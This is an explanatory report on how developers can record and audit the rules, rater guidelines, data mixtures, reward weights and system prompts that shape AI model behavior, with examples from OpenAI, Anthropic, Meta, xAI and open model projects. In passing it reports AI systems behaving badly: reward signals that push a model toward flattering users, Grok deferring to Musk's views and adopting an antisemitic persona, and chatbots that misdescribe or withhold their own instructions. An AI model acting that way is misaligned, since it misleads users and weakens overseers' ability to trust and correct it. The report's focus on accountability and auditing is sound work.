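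The raters usually work for a contractor, so part of the chain from a model's behavior to its owner lies outside the developer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the best public description of how rater instructions develop in practice. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and revised them during the project as they learned what they wanted to measure. They also answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

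The priorities in the guidelines also changed. The researchers asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Both instructions were defensible, but an auditor who found only the evaluation instructions would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had trained the model to value truthfulness over helpfulness.

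A clarification in chat can matter as much as a formal revision. Say a rater asks our developer whether "Great question!" counts as warmth or flattery, and a researcher replies that it's fine. Raters who read the reply now have a new rule that those who were offline that day don't know about. The developer could record the question, the answer, the time, the name of the person who replied and which raters saw it in a short entry. Staff would then add the ruling to the next version of the guideline or reverse it.

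A vendor's staff may answer many of these questions before they reach the developer. They may also write training slides or a qualifying test, which can shape the labels more than the official document does. Before signing the contract, the developer should ask to receive all of this material along with the labels. Lambert warns that default contract terms often prohibit buyers from publishing what they have bought. A developer that expects an audit should check that these terms would still let it show the material to an auditor in confidence.

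Raters also disagree when they have the same instructions. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That average could describe two very different situations. If a fraction p of raters prefers one answer in a pair, the chance that two random raters agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

The formula gives about 0.73 if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair (0.84² + 0.16²). It also gives 0.73 if they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54% (0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5). In the first case, raters make occasional mistakes across all pairs. In the second, the guideline works for nearly half the pairs and gives no usable direction for the rest. An auditor needs several raters' individual labels for at least a sample of pairs to distinguish these cases, so a developer that keeps only the majority vote discards the best evidence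 that a rule was unclear.

### When the grader's rubric is the guideline

An AI grader has no shared chat room or training slides, so its prompt is the complete guideline for every answer it scores and is easier to preserve than the guidance given to human raters. The prompt needs the same fields as a rule for human raters, including a reason and an approver, but it often sits in a code repository, where engineers may treat it as an implementation detail.

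The record also has to identify the grading model and its settings, because two models can apply the same rubric differently. Before switching graders, our developer could run the old and new ones on the same 1,000 pairs of answers. Suppose the new grader reverses 70 verdicts, 55 of them in favor of the warmer answer. In practice, the rubric now favors warmth more than it did before, even though its wording is unchanged. Whoever approved the new grader has made a decision about the model's behavior, possibly without knowing it.

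Some training methods need almost no rater guidelines. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning models a set of safety policies. The researchers showed a model the policy relevant to each prompt and had it write an answer that reasoned about the policy. They then removed the policy from the prompt and trained on what was left. A second model, which could read the policy, judged the quality of the answers. No human had to translate the policy into instructions for raters, so there were fewer points at which its meaning could shift. But the final training prompts don't contain the policy, so an auditor would need a separate record of which version the model had seen. That record would also have to show how the researchers had categorized each prompt, because they gave the model detailed rules only for that prompt's category.

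### CrowdWorkSheets and its successors

Researchers worked out much of what to ask about human raters before chatbots became popular. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a template of questions for people who build datasets with crowd workers. The questions cover task design, the choice of annotators and platform, analysis, release and maintenance. They include how the creators chose the wording of the instructions, whether they checked that annotators understood them, and how they communicated with annotators. They also cover whether the creators analyzed disagreement and how individual answers relate to the final labels.

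These questions cover much of the chain from guideline to label, and our developer could reuse most of them. Díaz and colleagues were especially concerned with who the annotators are, since people with different backgrounds and experience can reasonably label the same item differently. Auditors need this information too. If most raters came from a place where effusive praise is normal politeness, that could explain an overly warm model better than any sentence in the guidelines. However, the template documents datasets, so somebody could complete it without naming the person who approved an instruction or the models later trained on the labels.

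Later datasets have put some of these ideas into practice. Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues (2023) released *DICES*, a collection of chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by dozens of people, along with information about the raters' backgrounds. One part has more than 100 raters for every conversation. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset includes raters' written justifications for their choices, which labels alone would not record.

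Developers have been slower to document the data behind their own models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He counts preference data collection among the most opaque parts of the process. Companies with closed models may keep good internal records, but outsiders can't check whether those records answer the questions in CrowdWorkSheets or similar ones.

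### What developers publish about their rules

Published rules are easier to examine. OpenAI's Model Spec has the fullest public history of any major developer's spec, with dated versions, a changelog and source text in a public repository. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize many of the revisions. In October 2025, for example, the company extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section to discourage emotional reliance on the model. In August 2026, it removed guidance it considered outdated because it was written for models that did not reason before answering.

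These notes give the purpose of a change, but rarely the evidence for it or the alternatives OpenAI rejected. They are also selective. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for every update and directed readers to the Model Spec's website instead.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a much larger revision, which reorganized the whole document around five values. Revisions this large make a version history harder to use. For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) had a separate document made to compare the old and new texts, and found many passages that OpenAI had moved or reworded piecemeal. A simple diff may show a moved rule as one deletion and one addition. Giving each clause a permanent identifier would let readers follow it to its new location.

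One of the changes Mowshowitz found was to the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. OpenAI moved the rule from root level, where neither users nor developers could override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The changelog line he quotes gives the new level but no reason. He was sorry to see the change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. A reason from OpenAI would have helped settle whether the company intended it to make a difference.

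He also objected to the description of some deletions as removing style guidance. OpenAI had dropped whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he thinks were about more than style. Whoever writes a changelog has to interpret the changes, and readers may disagree, so a changelog works best as an index to the exact text.

The owner of a Model Spec revision is less clear. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. This process probably catches mistakes that one person would miss. It also spreads responsibility in the way Nissenbaum described, unless an internal record shows who made the final decision on each clause.

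Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) documents authorship better. Anthropic credits Amanda Askell as the primary author and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts, and describes what several other people contributed. An outsider therefore knows whom to ask about the text, but the credits do not identify who at Anthropic decided to train its models on this version.

The constitution also contains far more reasoning than most specs. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations, addressed largely to the model, of why Claude should behave in certain ways. But even a long justification of a rule can omit the reasons for the revision, which an auditor would also want. These include what had gone wrong under the earlier principles, which drafts the staff rejected and what they found when they tested the new text.

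Anthropic says more than OpenAI about how its specification is used in training. Claude models use the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. This gives an auditor good reason to look for a direct link between a sentence in the constitution and a model's behavior, but to trace that link they would still need the dataset and model versions, which Anthropic hasn't published.

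Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, published in full since 2015, are a useful public example of rater guidelines from outside language models. They run to well over 100 pages and cover how external raters should judge web pages and search results, with many worked examples and an explanation of the right rating for each. AI developers seldom publish their rater guidelines in such detail. An appendix to Google's guidelines lists changes by date, usually in a line or two about a clarified definition or new examples, but it gives little of the reasoning and no names. Google says it uses the ratings to evaluate its search systems and that they do not directly affect how any page ranks. Even complete rater guidelines therefore reveal little about how raters' judgments affect the product.

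### Meta's internal content standards

The public rarely sees a company's internal rules for its chatbots along with who approved them. In August 2025, Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz into a leaked Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The document was more than 200 pages long and, among other things, allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

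Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. But several departments had approved the 200-page document, and Stone's explanation leaves open whether they accepted the examples or didn't notice them.

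The public can't tell which, because the approvals covered the whole document rather than particular passages. A better record would show who reviewed each section and when each example was added. It might show that an engineer added the worst examples after the lawyers had finished. The list of departments still narrows the search considerably, and it is more than OpenAI or Google has published about its own approvals. But only a person can explain the reasoning behind an approval, and the chief ethicist is the only approver whose post identifies an individual.

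The standards also noted that they did not necessarily describe ideal or preferable answers. They set a minimum, but if a contractor uses a list of acceptable answers to choose training examples, the model may learn to produce answers that the authors only meant to tolerate. Neither the document nor Reuters' account of it establishes how often that happened.

### Why a published change does not prove training

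A model may not yet behave as a new sentence in its spec describes. When OpenAI published the October 2026 revision, it said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and that it was testing new training methods to teach the values, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI had said in March that it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind the text, fail to cover unusual situations, or teach something the staff did not intend.

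A model's behavior can also lead to changes in its specification. OpenAI treats a conflict between trained behavior and the Model Spec as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either one. If it changes the document, an auditor who sees the new sentence and the matching behavior could easily conclude that the sentence caused the behavior, when the behavior came first. Removing a rule can also leave behavior unchanged. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work on hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

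Testing a model against its specification does little to show where its behavior came from. OpenAI has published an evaluation of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and the later GPT-5 models it tested score in the mid-to-high 80s overall. The tests cover only text conversations. A good score shows that a model behaves as a clause requires, but the model might have behaved that way before anybody wrote the clause. To connect the behavior to the clause, an auditor needs the list of datasets, graders and model versions that used the clause, and even then a reward signal with a large weight may have overridden it.

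This gap now matters in court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death lawsuit, Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* relies heavily on two dates in the Model Spec's history. The parents allege that on May 8, 2024, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to make users feel heard and stay in the conversation. They also allege that on February 12, 2025, OpenAI weakened its protections again by removing the topic from its list of disallowed content, while telling the model to take extra care in risky situations. They say the company made both changes to increase engagement. No court has ruled on these allegations.

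The public versions of the Model Spec can confirm only what its text said on each date. OpenAI published the first version on May 8, 2024, so outsiders would need the internal guidelines from before that day to check whether a stricter rule existed and who replaced it. GPT-4o launched five days later, when most of its training must already have been complete. If the new instruction shaped the model at launch, staff were probably working from an earlier draft, in which case the decision was made before the publication date.

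The complaint also describes the February revision as a "reprogramming". Publishing a document does not reprogram a model, although OpenAI may well have trained GPT-4o on similar rules before or after that date. The company's records should show which version of the model was live in the following weeks and whether its training data or graders used the revised clause. The link the plaintiffs allege would be much stronger if OpenAI used the clause in training, but if it never did, they would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the behavior they describe.

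The parents are suing OpenAI's companies, Sam Altman and "John Doe Employees 1-10", whom they could not identify. The complaint describes these employees as executives, managers and engineers who took part in decisions to rush GPT-4o's safety testing or to prioritize engagement over safeguards. It attributes the Model Spec's publication to OpenAI, Inc., the parent organization, and does not expressly say that these employees edited the document. The plaintiffs can therefore quote two revisions and give their exact dates, but they cannot name who wrote or approved either.

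OpenAI disputes the case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a post about safeguards the company hoped to improve, which it published the day the parents first sued, in August 2025. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm at least partly to misuse of ChatGPT.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case among the ChatGPT product liability cases that the court considered together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that Judge Stephen M. Murphy had coordinated 13 lawsuits, whereas MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and said he had paused them until a trial judge was assigned. KQED's *Families Suing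 OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families' lawsuits have since moved to a San Francisco courtroom and treats whether the law can hold the company responsible as an open question. The coordinated cases will share discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other. The plaintiffs say they will replace the John Does with real names once they learn them, and OpenAI's records of internal approvals, if it kept any, would be an obvious place to look for those names.

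## Recording data mixtures, reward signals and system-prompt edits

Developers usually keep the files that hold a model's training data, reward signals and system prompts, because their software needs those files to run. They can more easily lose track of why they chose a number, which options they rejected and what side effects a change had.

### The mixture manifest

A data mixture is the set of datasets in a training stage and the share given to each. Its record is a manifest, a list with an entry for every dataset. Suppose our developer's assistant still sounds cold to upset users, so the head of training data expands the set of warm conversations from 2,000 to 8,000:

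| Dataset | Origin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Written by people | 50,000 (50.0%) | 50,000 (47.2%) |
| Coding help | Output of an earlier assistant | 30,000 (30.0%) | 30,000 (28.3%) |
| Refusals | Synthetic, from templates | 18,000 (18.0%) | 18,000 (17.0%) |
| Warm replies to upset users | Written by people | 2,000 (2.0%) | 8,000 (7.5%) |

The developer edited only a different dataset, but the refusal data's share of the mixture fell by a percentage point. If the next model refuses fewer dangerous requests, an auditor who searches for edits to the refusal data will find none. The auditor could find the reduction by comparing the shares in the two manifests.

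Counting conversations can also understate a change. If the warm conversations average 900 tokens and the rest average 300, the warm set grew from 5.8% of all tokens to 19.7%. Fine-tuning usually averages errors over tokens, so the token shares are closer to the set's influence, and the manifest should state which unit it uses. It should also record repeats. The developer could have reached 8,000 by showing the model the same 2,000 conversations four times, which gives the same share but is more likely to teach it particular phrases.

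Each entry needs a version number and a content hash, which is a short string computed from the file. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character, so an auditor can tell whether two training runs used the same data even if someone edited the file without renaming it. A hash can't reveal what changed, so the developer has to keep the old file too. The open-source audit library that Ojewale and colleagues built records the version, origin, number of rows and preprocessing of each registered dataset, and optionally its hash. Those fields describe a single dataset, so the shares of the datasets in a training run need a separate entry.

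The manifest should also explain why the team chose 8,000. Perhaps testers still found the replies cold at 4,000, and at 16,000 the assistant consoled people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. Without that note, the next engineer may think the number is arbitrary and double it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how brief such a note can be. The team wanted its base model to handle longer texts without getting worse at short ones. In early experiments, a mixture with 66% long documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2.5 points, while one with 34% lowered them by 0.8. The team chose the 34% mixture. The report also describes a more elaborate filter, which the team dropped because it worked no better than discarding the most and least compressible fifths of the text. These choices concern the base model, but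 a post-training manifest could record its alternatives just as briefly.

A dataset's size is a poor guide to its importance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the composition of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which has about 2.1 million examples. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, supplies 302,406 of them, while a dataset called Hardcoded supplies 69, or roughly one in 30,000. Judging by its name, Hardcoded contains fixed answers to particular questions. If so, it may determine the model's entire reply to those questions, yet an auditor who sampled only the largest datasets would miss it.

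Filters can change partway through a run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes fine-tuning its largest model on 330 billion tokens. For the first 280 billion, the team used every example its pipelines had generated, including those that ended in a wrong answer. For the last 50 billion, it reused only the correct ones. A manifest entry of "filtered for correctness" would be wrong for roughly 85% of the tokens.

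In reinforcement learning, even an accurate list of prompts overstates what the model learned from. *WildTrace* (2026), a test of methods for detecting training data, retrained Olmo 3 models with a method that scores eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all eight answers get the same score, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *WildTrace* therefore tracked which prompts had produced differing scores and drew its test cases only from those. Our developer could log these prompts with little extra work, since the training software has already computed the scores. An auditor could then rule out prompts that were in the dataset but had no effect.

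### What a reward weight means

The record of a reward signal should include at least the signal's purpose, weight, scope and known side effects. Suppose our developer starts with weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on warmth, then adds a signal that predicts whether users will press the thumbs-up button. The developer gives the new signal a weight of 0.25 and reduces the other two so that the weights still add up to 1.

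| Signal | Purpose | Weight | Scope | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Keep answers accurate | 0.80 → 0.60 | All prompts | Long, hedged answers |
| Warmth | Carry out the spec's clause on warmth | 0.20 → 0.15 | All prompts | Flattery at higher weights |
| User approval | Learn from users' reactions | None → 0.25 | General chat only | Not yet measured |

Each of the old signals has lost a quarter of its weight. Correctness still counts four times as much as warmth, so the team could truthfully say it hadn't changed the balance between them. But take the two answers from the earlier example. The warm one scored 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for warmth, and the cool one scored 0.8 and 0.3. Under the old weights, the cool answer won by 0.70 to 0.66. Suppose users would give the warm answer 0.8 for approval and the cool one 0.6.

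With the new weights, the totals are:

Warm: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.695; cool: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675

Training now favors the warm answer. The cool answer would still lead by 0.03 on the two old signals alone, so any approval gap above 0.12 reverses the result (0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03).

The same decision can look different in a configuration file. If the engineers leave the old weights at 0.8 and 0.2 and add approval at 0.333, the three signals have the same proportions as before, but the file shows no change to correctness or warmth. This version also raises the total reward by a third without changing the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker. An auditor therefore needs both the raw numbers and the proportions.

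The weights on reward signals can be misleading, because a signal affects training only to the extent that it scores competing answers differently. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and approval a weight of 0.25, and competing answers to the same question usually differ by 0.05 on correctness and 0.3 on approval. The weighted differences are 0.03 and 0.075, so approval has two and a half times the influence of correctness despite its smaller weight. The developer could measure each signal's typical spread in a short trial run and add it to the record.

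In the scope entry, the developer should record where it applied a signal and where it measured the results. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins spread to answers without that prompt. For our developer, "General chat only" describes where the approval signal counts toward the reward, so the staff should still check whether the signal makes the assistant's code reviews more flattering. "Not yet measured" is a better entry for side effects than a blank, which a reader could take to mean that somebody looked and found none.

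When a reward signal causes a side effect, someone has to find every model that used that signal, including any still in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI traced the goblin side effect. A list of active training runs grouped by reward signal would immediately show which models need checking.

### Following outputs into the next model

Suppose our developer drops the approval signal before training assistant 5.0, but the new model still flatters users. The reward records for 5.0 contain nothing suspicious. Its coding data, however, came from assistant 4.2, which the developer had trained with the approval signal. An auditor can find this connection if the manifest names the exact model that wrote the examples, rather than just labeling them "synthetic".

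The entry should also include the system prompt the older model had when it wrote the training examples, and how staff chose which outputs to keep. If they asked version 4.2 to be playful and then deleted that instruction from the examples, version 5.0 would learn to be playful by default. If they kept only the answers a grader rated highest, version 5.0 would also learn that grader's preferences.

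Open projects reuse model outputs in the same way. For part of Olmo 3's data, the team had an Olmo 2 model write questions and exercises about long documents. The team had first tried several other open and closed models, but this passage of the report gives no reason for choosing Olmo 2. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier post-training project, built its preference data by comparing a partly trained model's answers with those of other language models.

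Developers can also combine several models into one without any new data. The K2-Horizon team trained separate versions of its largest model on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, each with its own rewards. It then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. An auditor who looked only for datasets and training runs could miss the merge, even though it brought in the effects of five sets of rewards. The record of a merged model should list every parent model and link to each one's reward records.

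A model's behavior is harder to trace when a parent model belongs to another company. K2-Horizon's fine-tuning examples came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, models from two Chinese developers. The team can record which models it used and what it asked them to do, but any record of why those models behave as they do is in their developers' files. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each organization in such a chain publish a signed reference to its own log entry, along with a few harmless details such as version numbers and hashes. An auditor could then confirm that two companies' records refer to the same model without seeing the rest of either log. This works only if the upstream company keeps records, and it has little incentive to do so for the benefit of outsiders.

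### What open projects publish

Tülu 3 set an early standard for openness in post-training in 2024 by releasing its data, training recipes, code and evaluation tools. Its team complained that new post-training methods often came without them. Current projects go further. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes releasing checkpoints from every major stage, including three stages of post-training, along with the training settings and data mixtures. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents eight stages of post-training, starting from another developer's public base model, in enough detail for a team with a few dozen servers to follow. The project commissioned no new human annotation, so an auditor would have no new rater guidelines to examine. Any human judgments would have come from the datasets and models it reused.

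K2-Horizon's release includes 380 checkpoints from six models and the logs of 58 training runs. Its downloadable datasets are for pre-training, and outsiders can regenerate the data for later training stages with the published pipelines. Regenerated data is useful for research but is weaker evidence than the original, because language models rarely produce the same text twice. The new dataset would resemble the original without matching it, and might lack an odd example that taught the model a habit. An auditor would want the original files, or at least their hashes.

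Outsiders can repeat the training of an open release, which they can seldom do with a closed one. *Alignment Pretraining* reused Olmo 3's fine-tuning and preference data on its own base models. *WildTrace* also repeated the reinforcement learning stage, starting from checkpoints the Olmo team had published. Checkpoints also show when a behavior changed. At the end of its middle stage of training, K2-Horizon's largest model got stuck repeating interrupt commands in 12.9% of its attempts at a set of terminal tasks. Reinforcement learning changed the form of these loops without making them rarer, and they disappeared during fine-tuning, so an investigator would know which stage's records to open.

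These reports explain some choices, mostly those decided by experiment. For example, K2-Horizon's smallest model gave less varied answers when the team trained it on math alone, so the team alternated math with coding. Choices that rest on judgment, such as what a model's tone should be, are harder to justify with a benchmark.

Records of who made each decision are even rarer. Tülu 3, Instella-MoE and K2-Horizon list weights, data, code and logs among their releases, but no approvals. *K2-Horizon* has a section on its contributors, which gives an auditor people to ask, but someone who helped build a dataset may not have decided to use it. Outsiders can therefore test what caused an open model's behavior more easily than they can find out who made the decisions behind it. A closed developer's internal records could include every approval but give outsiders no way to repeat the training.

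### A prompt edit as a release

For tracing, a system-prompt edit should have the same record as a new model version: the old and new text, the reason for the change, the reviewer, the test results, the share of users who received it at each moment and how to undo it. Developers can easily treat these edits as minor because they take only minutes.

Suppose our product manager deletes "encouraging" from the prompt. The record might show that flattery fell from 9% to 5% of test answers with assistant 4.2 while coding scores held steady, and that nobody had tested assistant 4.1, which some customers still used. It might also show that 10% of users got the new prompt on June 3, half on June 5 and everyone on June 8, and that restoring prompt 31 would reverse the change. An auditor who later finds a problem in 4.1 would see the gap in testing.

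Anthropic adopted several of these practices after its trouble with Claude Code. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and it now gives riskier changes a trial period and a gradual rollout. It also restricts model-specific instructions to the model they were written for, which addresses a weakness in the earlier episode, when length limits meant for Opus 4.7 also reached two older models.

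These promises cover testing and review, but Anthropic has not said whether it records a reason and an approver for every line. A writer for O'Reilly raised similar questions about its published prompts for other products. He or she asked what software the company used to manage versions, and whether it added fixes one at a time or tested them in batches, which the published text does not explain.

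### Which prompt did this user see?

Gradual rollouts reduce the damage from a bad edit, but two people using the same product at the same time can then have different prompts. Developers control these rollouts with feature flags, which are software switches that turn something on for some users and not for others. Three independent flags that each add a paragraph produce eight possible prompts, or sixteen if the prompt also depends on whether web search is on.

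If a user complains about flattery on June 4, the day after our developer began to remove "encouraging", the complaint is probably about the old prompt, which 90% of users still had that day. An auditor with only the prompt's edit history would miss this and conclude that the word was already gone.

To settle the question, the developer has to log a few things with each answer:

- the time and the exact model version
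- the version of the prompt template
- the state of every flag and experiment for that user
- any values the software inserted into the template
- a hash of the finished text

Logging once per conversation isn't enough, because a rollout can reach a user mid-conversation and some services switch models mid-session. The values inserted into the prompt need their own entry because they can change the hash even when nobody has edited the template. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, has a slot for the current date and time. To keep the log small, the developer can store each template once and refer to it by number. The log doesn't need to contain the user's messages.

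Some companies use a formula based on account numbers to assign people to experiments. They could recalculate an assignment later, but only if they kept the formula and the percentages for every hour of the rollout. Recording each assignment at the time is safer. The audit framework from Ojewale and colleagues has separate events for rollout changes and for changes to the serving setup, including prompt versions and flags. It logs individual requests as hashes and short redacted summaries.

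A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares how nine AI providers disclose changes to deployed systems. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version of a model its chatbot was running. A user who saves a strange answer and the model name shown on screen may therefore not have recorded enough to identify the exact model, let alone the system prompt.

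### Anthropic's and xAI's published prompts

Few companies show outsiders any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their deployed chat products. It gave OpenAI no credit, although OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, and readers found the ban on goblins in them.

| | Anthropic | xAI |
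|---|---|---|
| Where | A documentation page for each model | A GitHub repository |
| What it covers | One version of the core prompt for Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | Prompts for Grok's website and its features on X, and prefixes for models in the API |
| Known gaps | Other versions of the prompt, instructions for tools, Claude Code | Instructions that xAI blamed for the July 2025 failure |
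| History | Dated versions | Dated changes, line by line |
| Reasons | Readers usually have to guess | Given for some changes |

Anthropic states on its *System prompts* page that the published version applies to some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions it doesn't publish. Its system-prompt pages also don't cover Claude Code, so nobody could have learned from them about the length limits that made Claude Code worse in April 2026.

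Within those limits, the archive is useful. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer one had a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics. It appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. He may well be right, but the text would be the same whether a lawyer had requested the section or Anthropic had planned it months earlier and happened to finish it that week. A one-line reason from Anthropic would show which explanation was correct.

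His comparison also shows how a partial archive can mislead. The Fable 5 prompt told Claude it could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt omits this, so a reader of the two published files would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the rule. When Willison asked Claude about it, the model described similar rules and attributed them to a separate block of instructions that follows the core prompt. If that is accurate, Anthropic had moved the rule to a part it doesn't publish. The only evidence is the model's description of its own instructions, which may be wrong.

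Willison keeps Anthropic's system prompts in a Git repository to make them easy to compare. He built the commit history himself from the dates on Anthropic's pages, so it can't show who at the company made each change.

xAI's repository is closer to a working record, at least in form. In July 2025, the company found that Grok would search for Elon Musk's opinions when people asked for its own, and that it had picked up the surname "MechaHitler" from a meme. Willison (2025) linked xAI's explanation to the matching changes on GitHub, one of which told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. An outsider could see the problem, the reason and the new wording together. That is more than Anthropic's archive offers for the lyrics section, though xAI named no owner for the decision.

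The repository has been less dependable as a record of the prompts Grok actually used. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts that month had never appeared in it. Staff updated the repository by hand, and he recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, the latest update was from December 2025. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had left Grok's prompts unchanged for about six months or had stopped publishing its edits.

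A published prompt file can also differ from the text a model receives. xAI's prompts are Jinja templates, files with slots that software fills in and conditions that it checks for each conversation. A reader who doesn't know which conditions were true for a particular user can't tell which of the possible prompts the model received.

### Checking a published prompt against the deployed one

An outsider can start by asking the chatbot for its instructions, but the answer is weak evidence. Willison, for example, first reported that Grok 4 Heavy was blocking attempts to see its prompt, then added that the cause might be the website, which failed to display text in a certain format. He also noted that when the model did produce a prompt, it might have found the one for ordinary Grok 4 through a search.

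Testing a distinctive passage works better. Anthropic's lyrics section has an example where a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request and got nearly the same reply, with the axolotl. A model is very unlikely to invent that by chance, so the passage was almost certainly in the prompt he received, unless Anthropic had also trained the model on it. The test can't show that the prompt contained nothing else, because a hidden instruction about, say, a political topic would not affect a birthday banner.

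Someone could also send the published prompt through the API and compare the answers with those from the app. If they differ consistently, something else is influencing the app, but it could be another instruction, a safety filter or a different version of the model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) concludes that one cannot generally tell from a model's answers alone which part of the system produced an effect. A prompt is only one way to steer a chatbot. When someone asked xAI to disclose its other methods too, cofounder Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point", according to The Decoder.

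A stronger check would use hardware. Some processors can run software in a protected area and sign a statement about exactly what they loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out a design for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. Adapted to a chatbot, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes hashes of the approved model, prompt template and software in a public log that it can't quietly rewrite.
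2. When the service starts, the processor computes the same hashes from what it has loaded.
3. It signs them, together with the time and a fresh random number that prevents the developer from reusing an old statement.
4. An independent verifier compares the signed hashes with the published ones.

If they match, the prompt template is the published one, and the developer can keep the model's weights secret. However, the verifier must trust the chip's manufacturer. The protected area must also include every component that can add text to a conversation, or the developer could load the approved template and insert another instruction later.

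Ordinary digital signatures prove less. *AEX* (2026) proposes that an API sign each request and response so that customers can detect tampering in transit, but it states that this does not prove the absence of hidden prompts. If the provider is dishonest, a valid signature shows only that the provider signed the request and response.

Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they studied let outsiders confirm that the model, prompt and filters in use matched the ones the provider had evaluated. They worked from public documents and API access, so the companies may have better controls internally. They also point to Replicate, a hosting company that identifies every deployed version by a content hash and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash, but the example suggests that providers fail to link their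 tests to their deployed systems largely by choice. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log and disclose every change to a system prompt, filter or other component within a fixed period.

An auditor with access to a developer's files could run a simpler test without special hardware. They could draw a random sample of real conversations, look up the template version and flags logged for each, rebuild the prompt and compare it with the published text. This would catch an outdated repository or an undisclosed block of instructions, as long as nobody had altered the logs.

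## Naming owners and protecting the log

An auditor who rebuilds a prompt from the logs still needs to know who was responsible for it and whether anyone has changed the logs since. Developers can address the first need by deciding in advance who is responsible for each decision. Cryptography helps auditors detect changes to the logs, but it can't protect a decision that nobody recorded.

### Four roles in one decision

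When our imaginary developer expanded its set of warm conversations from 2,000 to 8,000, at least four people took part. Separate fields for their names allow the record to include all of them, whereas the software would probably fill a single field with the name of the engineer who saved the file.

| Role | Person | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Tester who found the replies cold | Describing the problem accurately |
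| Implementer | Data engineer | Making the change that the approver signed |
| Approver | Research lead | Checking the evidence before the training run |
| Owner | Head of training data | The decision and its effects |

The owner is responsible for the decision as long as it stays in force, while the approver's work ends with the signature. In a small team one person may have several roles, but nobody should approve their own proposal. When one person has several roles, the record should repeat their name so that no field is blank. The owner also needs the authority to reverse the decision, because otherwise they can be blamed for it but can't change it.

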